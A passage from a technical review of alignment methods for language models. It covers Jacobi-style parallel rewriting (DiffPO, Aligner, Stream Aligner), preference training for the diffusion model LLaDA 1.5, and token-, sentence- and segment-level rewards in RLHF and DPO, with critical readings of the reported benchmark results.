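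$$y_i^{(j+1)}=\arg\max_{v}\;\pi\big(v\mid x,\,y_{<i}^{(j)}\big),\qquad i=1,\ldots,n$$

The model updates all *n* positions in one pass, because the previous guess is known text that it can process in parallel, like a prompt. The updates stop when a pass changes nothing.

Suppose a customer asks when a parcel left, and greedy decoding would answer "It left on Tuesday". The table shows two starting guesses, with invented predictions:

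| | Poor first guess | Good first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | the the the the | It left on Monday |
| Pass 1 | It parcel parcel parcel | It left on Tuesday |
| Pass 2 | It left is is | It left on Tuesday |
| Pass 3 | It left on late | |
| Pass 4 | It left on Tuesday | |

The first token depends only on the prompt, so it is correct after one pass. The second is correct after two passes, and so on. In general, a block of *n* tokens needs at most *n* passes to reach the greedy output (*XPress*, 2026). With the poor guess, parallel decoding takes four passes, the same as writing one token at a time. With the good guess, one pass corrects the last word and a second confirms that nothing else changes.

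Savings come from passes that get more than one token right. If the first pass gets two tokens right, three passes produce at least four tokens, as *SJD++* (2025) points out for image generation. Language models rarely get more than one token right per pass without special training, because they seldom predict a correct token after incorrect ones. Kou and colleagues cite an average speedup of only 1.05 times for an unmodified model.

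A single pass over a short block takes little longer than a pass over one token. In *Fast Chain-of-Thought* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 graphics card took almost the same time with a 38-token window as with ordinary decoding. The total computation still rises, which matters mainly on a busy server. With the poor guess above, the model processes 16 tokens instead of 4, or 10 if it skips positions that have settled.

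If a model runs Jacobi decoding until nothing changes, a better starting guess reduces the number of passes but doesn't change the final text. Both columns end with the same sentence because only the greedy output satisfies all four equations.

### Training a model to settle in fewer passes

Kou and colleagues first run Jacobi decoding with the original model and record every intermediate guess. They then use a consistency loss to train a model to predict the final tokens directly from any of these guesses. An ordinary autoregressive loss, which trains the model to predict each next token of the final text, keeps its output close to the original model's.

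Recorded guesses usually start with correct tokens, followed by incorrect ones. Kou and colleagues randomly correct some of the wrong tokens so that the training data also includes correct tokens after mistakes. The trained models generated text 2.4 to 3.4 times faster on mathematics, code, database queries and open-ended chat, with almost no loss of accuracy on the first three. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model needed only about a million training tokens to reach the 3.4-times speedup on database queries.

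*Fast and Accurate Causal Parallel Decoding using Jacobi Forcing* (2025) reports speedups of up to 3.8 times, or nearly 4.0 with additional decoding techniques. *JetSpec++* (2026) applies Jacobi decoding to a small model that proposes tokens for a larger one to verify. All this work is about speed, whereas DiffPO uses similar training to change what the model writes.

### How DiffPO learns to rewrite

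Chen and colleagues build the training data in three steps:

1. Six language models each answer the same prompt from UltraFeedback.
2. A reward model, ArmoRM, scores the six answers.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the target, and the other five serve as drafts.

At each training step, the method picks one of the five drafts at random. Writing *y*<sup>+</sup> for the best answer and *y*<sup>−</sup> for the draft, the losses are

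$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y^{+}_{<i})\,\Big\|\,\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x,y^{-}_{<i})\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}_i\mid x,y^{+}_{<i})$$

The consistency loss trains the model to make the same prediction at position *i* after the start of the draft as after the start of the best answer. The bar over θ marks the second prediction as a fixed target during training. The autoregressive loss preserves the model's ability to write the best answer one token at a time. The total loss is the autoregressive loss plus 1,000 times the consistency loss, with *N* = 256.

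The order of the five drafts has no effect on these losses because every draft leads directly to the same target. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the ranked answers as a path from the worst draft to the best.

The method also pairs tokens by position, which makes more sense for Kou and colleagues than for DiffPO. Their intermediate guesses are attempts at the same text, so the fifth token of a guess corresponds to the fifth token of the result. Two models' answers don't line up this way. If the best answer begins "I am sorry about the delay" and the draft begins "Late parcels are normal", DiffPO must learn to predict "the" after "Late parcels are normal". Adding an apology to the start of a good draft also shifts every later word, so even the words worth keeping are in the wrong position.

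### Aligner reads the draft before correcting it

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already trained a separate model, Aligner, to correct drafts. It takes the question and the complete draft, then writes a new answer token by token. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators made the training data by revising draft answers, leaving good ones unchanged. The researchers first trained Aligner to copy answers, so that it wouldn't rewrite text that needed no correction, and then trained it on the revisions.

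Both methods work with any base model, including one available only through an API. They differ mainly in how they use the draft. Aligner can read the whole draft at every step, so it can detect a mistake in the draft's last sentence before writing the first sentence of its revision. In DiffPO's update rule, the draft is only the first guess, which the next guess replaces, and each position depends only on earlier tokens.

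The mathematical arguments for the two methods also differ. For the base model and Aligner combined, the probability of a corrected answer *y*<sub>c</sub> is a sum over every draft the base model might write. Write μ for Aligner and *y*<sub>o</sub> for one draft. The sum is at least as large as any single term, so

$$-\log\pi'(y_c\mid x)\;\le\;-\log\mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)-\log\pi(y_o\mid x)$$

Training Aligner reduces the first term on the right, and the second doesn't depend on Aligner, which justifies imitating corrections. Chen and colleagues set the aligned model's probability equal to the product for a single draft, leaving out the sum, and use this to connect DiffPO to the RLHF objective. They also argue that DiffPO stays close to the base model because the better answer comes from the worse one. But in their data, the two answers usually come from different models. They acknowledge that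 the method needs a more rigorous analysis.

Ji and colleagues tested Aligner on 11 base models. On two sets of safety-related questions, the 7-billion-parameter version improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. Their headline figure for helpfulness, 68.9%, matches the average gain on two other datasets, one of empathetic conversations and one of dialogue summaries. A smaller, 2-billion-parameter Aligner also helped a strong model, raising GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55.0% to 58.3%.

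### DiffPO's scores and where they come from

Chen and colleagues trained DiffPO-2B and DiffPO-9B from Google's Gemma 2 models and DiffPO-8B from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. "SFT" marks a base model with supervised training only, and SimPO is a training method related to DPO.

| Method | Llama-3-SFT | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral-SFT | Mistral-Instruct |
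|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.09 | 36.83 | 20.15 | 32.81 |
| ARGS | 9.06 | 31.83 | 11.07 | 26.60 |
| Aligner-7B | 20.41 | 32.53 | 18.27 | 28.88 |
| Best-of-4 | 35.14 | 45.10 | 33.36 | 34.75 |
| DPO | 29.84 | 47.20 | 31.28 | 35.60 |
| SimPO | 32.27 | 52.57 | 31.16 | 35.78 |
| DiffPO-8B | 36.24 | 36.44 | 34.42 | 35.92 |
| DiffPO-9B | 49.72 | 55.84 | 48.99 | 56.22 |

DiffPO-9B has the highest score in every column. DiffPO-8B greatly improves the two weaker base models. But it makes Llama-3-Instruct slightly worse, while best-of-4 raises that model's score by more than 8 points.

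DiffPO-8B scores between 34 and 37 whatever the draft, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 36.83 on its own. The simplest explanation is that DiffPO-8B mostly replaces the draft with the answer its backbone would have written. Jacobi decoding should do this if it runs until the text stops changing. The improvement on Llama-3-SFT would then come from replacing a weak model's answers with a stronger model's.

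DiffPO-2B shows the same pattern. Five base models scored between 15.6 and 51.6 alone, and between 39.4 and 43.9 with DiffPO-2B. It raised the scores of the weaker models but lowered that of Qwen2.5-14B from 51.6 to 43.7.

The same explanation probably accounts for much of DiffPO-9B's gain. Across 16 base models, including Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, the drafts scored from 15.6 to 54.9, while the rewritten answers scored from 49.0 to 59.7. On average, when a draft scored 10 points higher, the rewritten answer scored only about 2 points higher. The draft still affects the result, perhaps because decoding stops while the text is still changing, but the rewriting model matters far more.

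Chen and colleagues don't report a score for Gemma-2-9B-it answering the same questions alone, which is needed to measure the backbone's contribution. The rise from 46.1 to 58.2 for Llama-3-70B therefore isn't good evidence that a small model can improve a large model's answers, since the small model may simply write answers that the judge prefers.

The learning rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> in the paper's appendix is another reason to suspect the backbone. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so even 15,000 steps would change a weight by only about 0.000015. If the figure isn't a misprint, training hardly changed the models. The ablation tests are consistent with this, because DiffPO-8B's scores on Llama-3-Instruct stayed between 35.8 and 36.4 when the consistency loss was weighted differently or removed. That range is well within the sampling error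 for 805 questions.

The other benchmarks also have problems. ArmoRM both chose the training targets and scored the HH-RLHF responses, so those scores aren't independent. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 rates out of 10, the main results limit answers to 256 tokens. Under this limit, DiffPO-9B raised Llama-3-Instruct's score from 6.78 to 7.40, but allowing Llama-3-Instruct 512 tokens without DiffPO raised it to 7.87. DiffPO-9B raised that higher score by 0.68, but DiffPO-8B lowered it by 0.12.

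Chen and colleagues found that Aligner lowered the AlpacaEval 2 scores of all six base models they tested, whereas Ji and colleagues reported a gain for GPT-4 Turbo. The two teams used different base models and versions of Aligner. On MT-Bench, much of the drop came in the second turn, where Aligner lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 6.96 to 3.76. Ji and colleagues had listed multi-turn dialogue as future work.

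### The longest block was the slowest

Chen and colleagues also tested shorter blocks. DiffPO-8B rewrote the drafts of Llama-3-SFT in parallel within each block and moved from one block to the next in order:

| Block size (tokens) | AlpacaEval 2 score | Time (s) | MT-Bench score | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33.52 | 3,712 | 6.86 | 1,080 |
| 32 | 33.54 | 3,471 | 6.96 | 1,012 |
| 64 | 33.46 | 4,614 | 6.84 | 1,390 |
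| 128 | 32.98 | 5,510 | 6.81 | 1,520 |
| 256 | 36.24 | 7,520 | 6.77 | 1,937 |

On AlpacaEval 2, one 256-token block took more than twice as long as a series of 32-token blocks but scored 2.7 points higher. On MT-Bench, the longest block was the slowest and scored lowest, so the results don't show that rewriting the whole answer at once consistently improves quality.

The main results give DiffPO-8B an MT-Bench score of 6.96 on these drafts, supposedly with a block size of 256. In the block-size test, however, 32-token blocks score 6.96 and 256-token blocks score 6.77. The AlpacaEval 2 score in the main results, 36.24, does match the 256-token setting. The main results may therefore mix scores from two settings, one about twice as fast as the other.

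Long blocks probably take longer because each pass does more work on text that is likely to change. While the first sentence is still wrong, the model is predicting the last sentence from words that will be replaced. A single pass also has more than enough spare compute for a 32-token block, but a 256-token block would exceed it even on the idealised TPU v4 chip.

If every block had settled completely, all block sizes would have produced the same greedy output and differed only in speed. The differences in quality must come from decoding that stopped early, noise in the judging, or some detail of how the method handles the draft.

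### Whether parallel rewriting avoids the wait

Chen and colleagues write that working at the "sentence level", meaning the whole response, avoids the latency of token-level generation. This can be true only of the rewriting step, because the base model still writes the draft one token at a time. The user can't see any of the rewritten answer until the draft is complete.

In idealised timings for an 8-billion-parameter model, the base model takes 3.4 seconds to write a 256-token draft. A corrector of the same size that writes token by token, as Aligner does, takes about as long again, for a total of 6.8 seconds. If a parallel rewriter settled in 50 passes, it would add only about 0.7 seconds, for a total of about 4.1 seconds. This would be much faster than using Aligner but still slower than a model aligned by training, which takes 3.4 seconds.

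It is unclear how much time DiffPO saves because Chen and colleagues don't report the average number of passes. In one illustration, three parallel passes replace 11 token-by-token steps. The block-size test doesn't include token-by-token decoding with the same model, so it can't show how much time parallel decoding saved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra model adds latency. The title of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2025 no longer included the word "Efficient".

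### Correcting one sentence at a time

A corrector can start before the draft is complete. In *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the base model writes one sentence, and a small model copies or rewrites it. The result joins the prefix, and the base model continues from there.

In their tests, Aligner took 10 times longer than Stream Aligner to produce the first token, with correctors of the same size. Stream Aligner also took 20% less time per token. Aligner's delay comes from waiting for the complete draft, so DiffPO should have the same problem.

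Working sentence by sentence also lets the base model build on each correction. In the parcel reply, the corrector might replace the guess about the depot with a request for the order number. The base model then writes a closing sentence that fits the request, whereas Aligner would have to rewrite the ending itself. This may explain why smaller correctors were enough in mathematics. With Llama3-70B-Instruct as the base model, a 2-billion-parameter Stream Aligner performed about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Aligner.

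More rounds of correction don't always help. With a 2-billion-parameter corrector and Llama2-70B-chat, Lou and colleagues measured helpfulness as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses against the uncorrected model. Helpfulness peaked at 76.1 after three rounds and fell to 9.9 after ten, below Aligner's 21.3. They blame the drop on increasingly wordy answers. Harmlessness was 9.7, −23.1 and −13.0 in rounds three, four and five, which they attribute to unstable evaluation. Their main reported gains, 41.2 in helpfulness and 36.0 in harmlessness, both come from round seven, so these gains depend on choosing when to stop.

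### When the base model itself writes in parallel

A diffusion language model doesn't need a separate draft. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, learned by restoring hidden tokens in text. It starts with every position of the response hidden and fills them in over several steps. Unlike Jacobi decoding, it doesn't have to reproduce the output of token-by-token decoding.

Preference training is harder for such a model. DPO needs the probability of the whole response, which an ordinary language model calculates exactly by multiplying its token probabilities. A diffusion model can fill in the same response in many orders, so Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, replace the exact log-probability with a lower bound:

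$$\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathcal{B}_\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\big[\ell_\pi(y_t,t,y\mid x)\big]$$

Here *t* sets the share of tokens to hide, *y*<sub>t</sub> is the response with those tokens hidden, and ℓ measures how well the model restores them. The exact average covers too many patterns of hidden tokens to compute, so training samples a few. The estimate depends on which tokens those samples hide, because "am" in "I am sorry about the delay", for example, is easier to restore than "delay".

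DPO combines four such estimates, one from the trained model and one from the reference model for each of the two responses. Random errors in the combined score *s* also bias the loss, −log σ(*s*). If the true score is 0, the loss should be 0.69, but if the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the average loss is 1.13.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the noise by taking more samples, using a different share of hidden tokens for each sample, and hiding the same tokens when scoring a response with the trained and reference models. The last change largely cancels the errors that the two models share. Going from one sample to eight cut the variance of the score from 44.0 to 1.0 and raised accuracy on GSM8K from 80.1% to 83.3%. It also made preference training take about eight times as much computation, which was still less than 0.5% of the computation used for pre-training.

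Lower variance didn't always mean better answers. With four samples, hiding different tokens for the two models raised the variance from 2.2 to 2,184. The HumanEval coding score fell from 51.2 to 47.0, but the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 13.9 to 15.6.

With eight samples and 350,000 preference pairs, the new model, LLaDA 1.5, improved on LLaDA in all nine benchmarks. Six of them show the range:

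| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard (user requests) | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.3 |

These results show that preferences about whole responses can improve a model that doesn't write from left to right. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to KTO, a training method that doesn't need paired responses. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes LLaDA 1.5's gains as significant and consistent.

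Zhu and colleagues reported no generation times. They chose the best sampling strategy for each task, which sometimes meant generating text in blocks from left to right. A diffusion model is faster than an ordinary one only if it fills in enough tokens per step, and their benchmark scores don't show how preference training affects that number.

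## Rewarding tokens, segments or responses during training

Whether developers reward tokens, segments or whole responses affects how much computation training takes and what the model learns, but it adds no computation when the model is used.

### One score for many tokens

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, and training then makes each token in the response more or less likely according to that token's credit. In a simple version, the credit is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response, minus an average.

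Suppose the model writes the courteous reply about the late parcel without access to the shipping records, so the sentence about the depot is a guess. The reply still scores 0.6 above the model's average for that prompt. A response reward places all 0.6 at the end. Rewards for grammatical sentences might be 1.0 for the apology, −0.7 for the guess and 0.3 for the promise of Thursday. Token rewards might be 0.8 for "sorry", 0.2 for "delay", −0.5 for "depot", −0.2 for "morning" and 0.3 for "Thursday". Each set adds up to 0.6, but the credits differ. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the full stops:

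| Part of the reply | Credit from a response reward | Credit from sentence rewards | Credit from token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am sorry | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| about the delay | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| The parcel left our depot | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| this morning | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| It should reach you by Thursday | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

With the response reward, training makes the guess more likely because it appeared in a good reply. Over many replies this corrects itself, since replies with the guess score lower on average than replies without it. But if the guess lowers the reward by 0.7 and rewards otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 16 replies of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. A sentence reward can supply the same information from a single reply. If the reward model wrongly gives the guess a high score, though, training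 reinforces the mistake just as quickly.

In the token column, "About the delay" is harmless but has negative credit, because its credit includes the penalty for the guess that came later. PPO reduces this problem with a value model, which predicts the reward still to come from each prefix. Each token then gets credit for how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. PPO therefore has token-level credits even when the only reward arrives at the end, though they are estimates because the value model is learned.

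### Scoring a sentence by the change it makes

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* trains a reward model to score individual sentences using only preferences between complete responses.

The score at the end of a sentence reflects everything written so far, not just that sentence. Qiu and colleagues therefore subtract the score at the start. For sentence *c*<sub>i</sub>,

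$$\hat r(c_i)=r(x,c_1,\ldots,c_i)-r(x,c_1,\ldots,c_{i-1})$$

If the scores are 0 after the prompt, 1.2 after the apology, 0.6 after the guess and 1.4 at the end, the three sentences get rewards of 1.2, −0.6 and 0.8.

Adding these differences up gives 1.4, which is just the final score, so training on the plain sum would produce an ordinary response-level reward model. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by giving each sentence a learned weight:

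$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,\hat r(c_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(q^\top k_i)}{\sum_j\exp(q^\top k_j)}$$

The vector *q* represents the complete response and *k*<sub>i</sub> represents the text up to the end of sentence *i*. Sentences whose *k*<sub>i</sub> matches *q* more closely get more weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the reply would score 0.18, because the guess has the largest weight. The Bradley-Terry loss then compares these weighted totals.

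On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 preference pairs for testing reward models, this model was 2.7% more accurate on average than a response-level model with the same base model and training data. The gain was largest on reasoning, at 7.1%. Using it to pick the best of 32 responses on AlpacaEval gave a win rate about 7% higher than using the response-level or token-level reward model. Leaving out either the differences or the learned weights generally made results worse.

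A better reward model could improve training even if it gave only one score per response. To test this, Qiu and colleagues compared training on a weighted reward for each sentence with training on the sum of those rewards, given at the end of the response. The two methods differ only in the unit credited. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

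| Reward during training | Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | Tülu 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Tülu 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level reward model | 56.0% | 74.9% | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Response-level model, differences as sentence rewards | 57.9% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| Sentence-level model, one total at the end | 60.3% | 74.4% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Sentence-level model, separate sentence rewards | 60.3% | 76.0% | 71.5% | 63.0% |

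Rewarding sentences separately made no clear difference for the smaller model, so its gain on AlpacaEval came from the better reward model. The larger model gained about 12 points on AlpacaEval, 4 from the better reward model and 8 from rewarding sentences separately. With separate sentence rewards, the larger model also reached higher rewards in the same training time.

The second row shows results from using the differences between an ordinary reward model's scores for successive prefixes as rewards. With the 3-billion-parameter model, answers were less than half as long as those from response-level training, and the Arena-Hard win rate collapsed. This is surprising because the differences add up to the ordinary final score, apart from a constant for the prompt, so in theory training has the same objective. Noisy scores for unfinished text are a likely cause, and the rescaling of rewards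 during training may have made the problem worse.

### Rewarding segments of uneven length

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits responses by entropy, much as CARDS does during generation. A new segment begins wherever the model's next-token entropy exceeds 1.75. The reward model scores each segment in context, and the response's score is the average of its segment scores. Training again uses only preferences between complete responses.

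An average works for comparing two responses, but PPO adds rewards up. If a typical segment scores above zero, the model can earn more simply by writing more segments. Scores also vary with position, because openings and endings differ. Yin and colleagues therefore adjust each score for where the segment falls:

$$r\;\leftarrow\;\frac{r-\mu(p)}{s(p)},\qquad \mu(p)=a\log p+b,\quad s(p)=c\log p+d$$

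*p* is the segment's position as a fraction of the response, and μ and *s* are the expected mean and standard deviation of rewards at that position. They fit μ and *s* to a set of existing responses. After normalization, an average segment has a reward of about zero. They then divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens, so a five-token segment with a reward of 1 gives each token 0.2.

The adjustment mattered more than the choice of unit. With a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini model, segment rewards gave a length-controlled win rate of 31.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.1% for response rewards. Without adjustment, segment rewards gave 19.6%, little better than the 18.9% the model scored before training. Adjusting all segment rewards with a single mean and standard deviation gave 17.3%.

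Results also depended on how the segment's reward was distributed among its tokens. Placing it all on the last token produced longer answers and an AlpacaEval score of 26.0%, but the highest Arena-Hard score of any version. That score was 39.1%, compared with 34.0% for the equal split. Giving every token the full reward made answers shorter and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 23.0%.

Two mixed versions test the effects of the reward model and the credited unit separately. The first used the segment-level reward model but gave the total as a single reward at the end of the response. It scored 27.2% on AlpacaEval 2, the same as ordinary response rewards, so the whole gain in this test came from crediting segments. The second used the response-level reward model to score segments. It scored 14.4%, below the untrained model, and its answers were about a third as long. This agrees with the results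 for ARGS. A reward model trained only on finished responses scores unfinished ones poorly, in training as well as during generation.

Yin and colleagues also tried an entropy threshold of 1.5, which produces finer segments, but it did worse than thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25. They report that segments in that range average 10 to 22 tokens, or about 3 to 7 words. An English word usually takes one or two tokens, so these figures are inconsistent and the best segment length in words is uncertain.

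### Whether single tokens are too small

Both teams also trained models with token rewards. The next table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores followed by Arena-Hard scores. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because Yin and colleagues compared responses with those of fixed GPT-4 models, whereas Qiu and colleagues used each model's starting point.

| Model | Tested by | Response rewards | Token rewards | Segment or sentence rewards |
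|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Yin and colleagues | 27.1 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 27.2 | 31.1 / 34.0 |
| Phi-3.1-mini | Yin and colleagues | 19.4 / 19.5 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 26.2 / 28.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yin and colleagues | 21.2 / 18.7 | 23.8 / 26.0 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Qiu and colleagues | 56.0 / 74.9 | 55.1 / 74.7 | 60.3 / 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Qiu and colleagues | 59.7 / 58.7 | 60.9 / 63.8 | 71.5 / 63.0 |

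Token rewards beat response rewards in seven of the ten comparisons, which supports Yang and colleagues' argument that rewarding only at the end makes learning harder. Qiu and colleagues' token baseline follows Yang and colleagues' method of summing token rewards. On two of the three models that Yin and colleagues tested, token rewards were clearly better than response rewards on Arena-Hard. Their statement that token rewards fail to improve generally on response rewards holds only for the third model, Phi-3-mini.

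Segments or sentences scored highest in nine of the ten comparisons. The usual explanation is that a token means too little by itself. More precisely, an ordinary reward model reads from left to right, so it scores each token before reading the next ones. In "Your parcel is not lost", it scores "not" before it has read the next word, which could be "lost" or "coming". A score at the end of the segment covers "not" and the word after it.

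This limit comes from the reward model's design, not from rewarding individual tokens. The complete response already exists during training, so a reward model could read all of it before scoring any part. Qiu and colleagues partly do this by making their sentence weights depend on the whole response.

Examples from both papers suggest that token scores are erratic. Yin and colleagues show an answer about earthquakes that repeats its last sentence several times. Their segment model gave the repeated sentences low rewards, but their token model gave high rewards to some of the tokens in them. With Llama 3.2 3B, training on token rewards also produced answers more than four times as long as those produced by training on response rewards, which is consistent with token rewards failing to discourage padding.

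Still, the table probably overstates the advantage of segments. Each team tuned its own method, and the segment method depended heavily on its adjustment for position. If the adjustment for token rewards was less suitable, that explains some of the gap between tokens and segments.

Yin and colleagues also tested a third unit, which they call a sentence, but they also split text at commas, colons and semicolons, so many of the pieces are clauses. On Phi-3-mini, sentence rewards scored 25.6% on AlpacaEval 2, below response rewards, but did slightly better than response rewards on Arena-Hard. They also produced the longest answers. Rewarding units of intermediate length therefore does not guarantee a good result, and the way a method calculates and combines the scores matters too.

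### Crediting several tokens as one action

*MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the single reward at the end of the response but changes what PPO treats as one decision. The model still generates one token at a time, but training groups neighbouring tokens into "macro actions", and all the tokens in a group receive the same credit. The probability of a group is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

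They tried four rules for forming groups:

- a fixed number of tokens, which became the default;
- a random length of 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens;
- phrases of up to five tokens from a grammatical analysis;
- perplexity, where a group continues as long as each new token makes it more predictable on average, and ends when the next token would make it less so.

The courteous reply, split into groups of five tokens, becomes "I am sorry about the / delay. The parcel left / our depot this morning. / It should reach you by / Thursday." PPO then makes five decisions instead of 22.

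Making fewer decisions per response helps because of how PPO estimates credit. PPO combines the actual rewards with the value model's predictions, and under a common setting the weight of the final reward falls by 5% with each decision between it and the token being credited. At the first token of a 256-token response, the final reward's direct weight is about two in a million, so that token's credit depends almost entirely on the value model. The weight rises to about 7% with groups of five tokens, and to 100% if the whole response is one action.

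Grouping tokens into a single action also affects PPO's limit on how far one round of training can change an action's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and five neighbouring tokens have each become 5% more likely. Each token is within the limit, but the group has become 28% more likely and exceeds it. Some of the benefit of grouping may therefore come from different limits on the updates rather than from better credit assignment.

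Chai and colleagues trained Gemma models of 2, 7 and 27 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, the 2-billion-parameter model needed about 1,700 updates to reach the reward that ordinary PPO reached after 3,700. They put the overall saving at 1.7 to 2 times, with no extra computation per update. Quality at the end of training also improved:

| Task and model size | Reward, PPO | Reward, grouped | Win rate of grouped, GPT-4 | Win rate of grouped, people |
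|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2B | 0.84 | 1.41 | 78% | 74% |
| Summaries, 7B | 1.90 | 2.47 | 86% | 69% |
| Dialogue, 2B | 1.31 | 1.55 | 58% | 52% |
| Dialogue, 7B | 1.05 | 1.24 | 72% | 56% |

The 0.57 rise in reward, from 1.90 to 2.47, corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. Chai and colleagues describe it as a 30% gain, but a percentage makes little sense because the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

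The win rates come from only 50 prompts per task, so their standard errors are 5 to 7 percentage points. The improvement in summaries is clear, but the human judgements of dialogue are consistent with a tie. GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on only 58% of the summary pairs for the smaller model and 64% for the larger.

Coding tasks give stronger evidence because neither the reward nor the test depends on a judge's taste. On 5,000 problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises, grouping raised the share solved at the first attempt from 7.0% to 9.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 4.9% to 5.5% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

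Chai and colleagues tested groups of 3, 5 and 10 tokens, and the whole response as one group, on summaries and dialogue. All four earned higher rewards than ordinary PPO. Using the whole response earned the highest reward on summaries, while groups of 10 did best on dialogue. But GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained with groups of five, which offered the best balance of relevance, coherence and consistency. The reward comparison uses the same reward model as the training, so GPT-4's preference may be the better guide to quality.

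These results seem to conflict with the papers on segment rewards, where units smaller than the response usually helped. Smaller units are useful when they can be scored accurately, because a reward for each sentence, for example, gives PPO new information. In MA-RLHF, the only reward is the final score, so dividing the response more finely adds no information and makes PPO depend more on the value model.

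The results for different grouping rules also weaken the argument that segments should be meaningful units. A fixed group such as "delay. The parcel left" is not a natural unit of language, yet training with fixed or random groups produced higher rewards than training with grammatical phrases. GPT-4 rated random groups best on relevance, coherence and consistency, and perplexity-based groups best on fluency. Evidently, a segment does not need to make sense for PPO to assign it shared credit, though it may need to for a reward model to score it.

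Segment Policy Optimization, a 2025 method, estimates a segment's credit by generating completions from the segment's start and end and comparing their outcomes. The evidence for it comes from mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer, so it is unclear how well the method works on open-ended questions, where no such check exists.

### Training directly on preference pairs

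DPO needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the ideal policy π\* for the reward gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two responses answer the same prompt, so DPO can put this expression for the reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the model π<sub>θ</sub> itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

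The loss compares complete responses, but the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Each token therefore has an implied credit:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If training raises the probability of the token "sorry" from 0.5 to 0.8 and β is 0.1, the token's credit is 0.047. A full stop whose probability doesn't change has a credit of zero.

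Within one pair, DPO pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred response with equal strength, and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one. Tokens end up with different credit because they recur across pairs. The "the" after "sorry about" appears in both preferred and rejected responses, so the pushes mostly cancel, while "sorry" appears more often in preferred responses and gets a net push up. Rafailov and colleagues used this property to show that a DPO model can be interpreted as a token-level model of reward.

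TDPO, a token-level form of DPO from 2024, adds a KL term to each token's credit:

$$A_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The extra term makes the average credit zero at every prefix when the reference model chooses the next token. A positive credit then means that a token is better than the reference model's average choice at that point. The added terms also let TDPO control drift at each token rather than only over the whole response. TDPO still applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the totals, so it models people's preferences between whole responses.

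Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, go further with Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which assumes a separate preference at every position:

$$P(y_{w,t}\succ y_{l,t})=\sigma\big(S(x,y_{w,<t},y_{w,t})-S(x,y_{l,<t},y_{l,t})\big)$$

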